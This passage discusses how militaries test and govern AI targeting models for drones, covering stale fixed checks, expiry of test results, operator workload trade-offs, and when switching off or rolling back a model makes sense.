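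The fixed check can't show whether the enemy has changed, because its pictures are old. If an army ran only fixed checks, every update for a year could pass while the detection rate in the field fell. The army also needs the expiry conditions.

Of the three, limits on use reduce the system's usefulness most. When a report expires, the army could require an operator to watch each drone closely, keep the model off roads with civilian traffic, or let it suggest only types of target it still recognises well. In the earlier example, an operator and the model together found 88% of striped trucks when the operator watched one drone, but 52% when the operator watched four. If each drone covers a different road with 100 striped trucks, limiting the operator to one drone gives civilians more protection from a careless strike, but the operator finds 88 trucks instead of 208.

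Switching a model off when its test results expire may be justified on a road full of civilian cars, but probably isn't on a track near the front that only soldiers use. For a gun that defends a base against a mass drone attack, switching the model off could lead to more deaths than leaving it on. Expiry should therefore trigger limits that depend on the place and the weapon. If expiry always grounded the weapon, commanders would ignore it or programme managers would set the expiry date years ahead.

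The Pentagon's manual also suggests going back to an earlier version or a safer mode if a fielded system performs badly. Going back makes sense if an update caused the problem, but if a change in the enemy caused it, the earlier version will usually be even further out of date.
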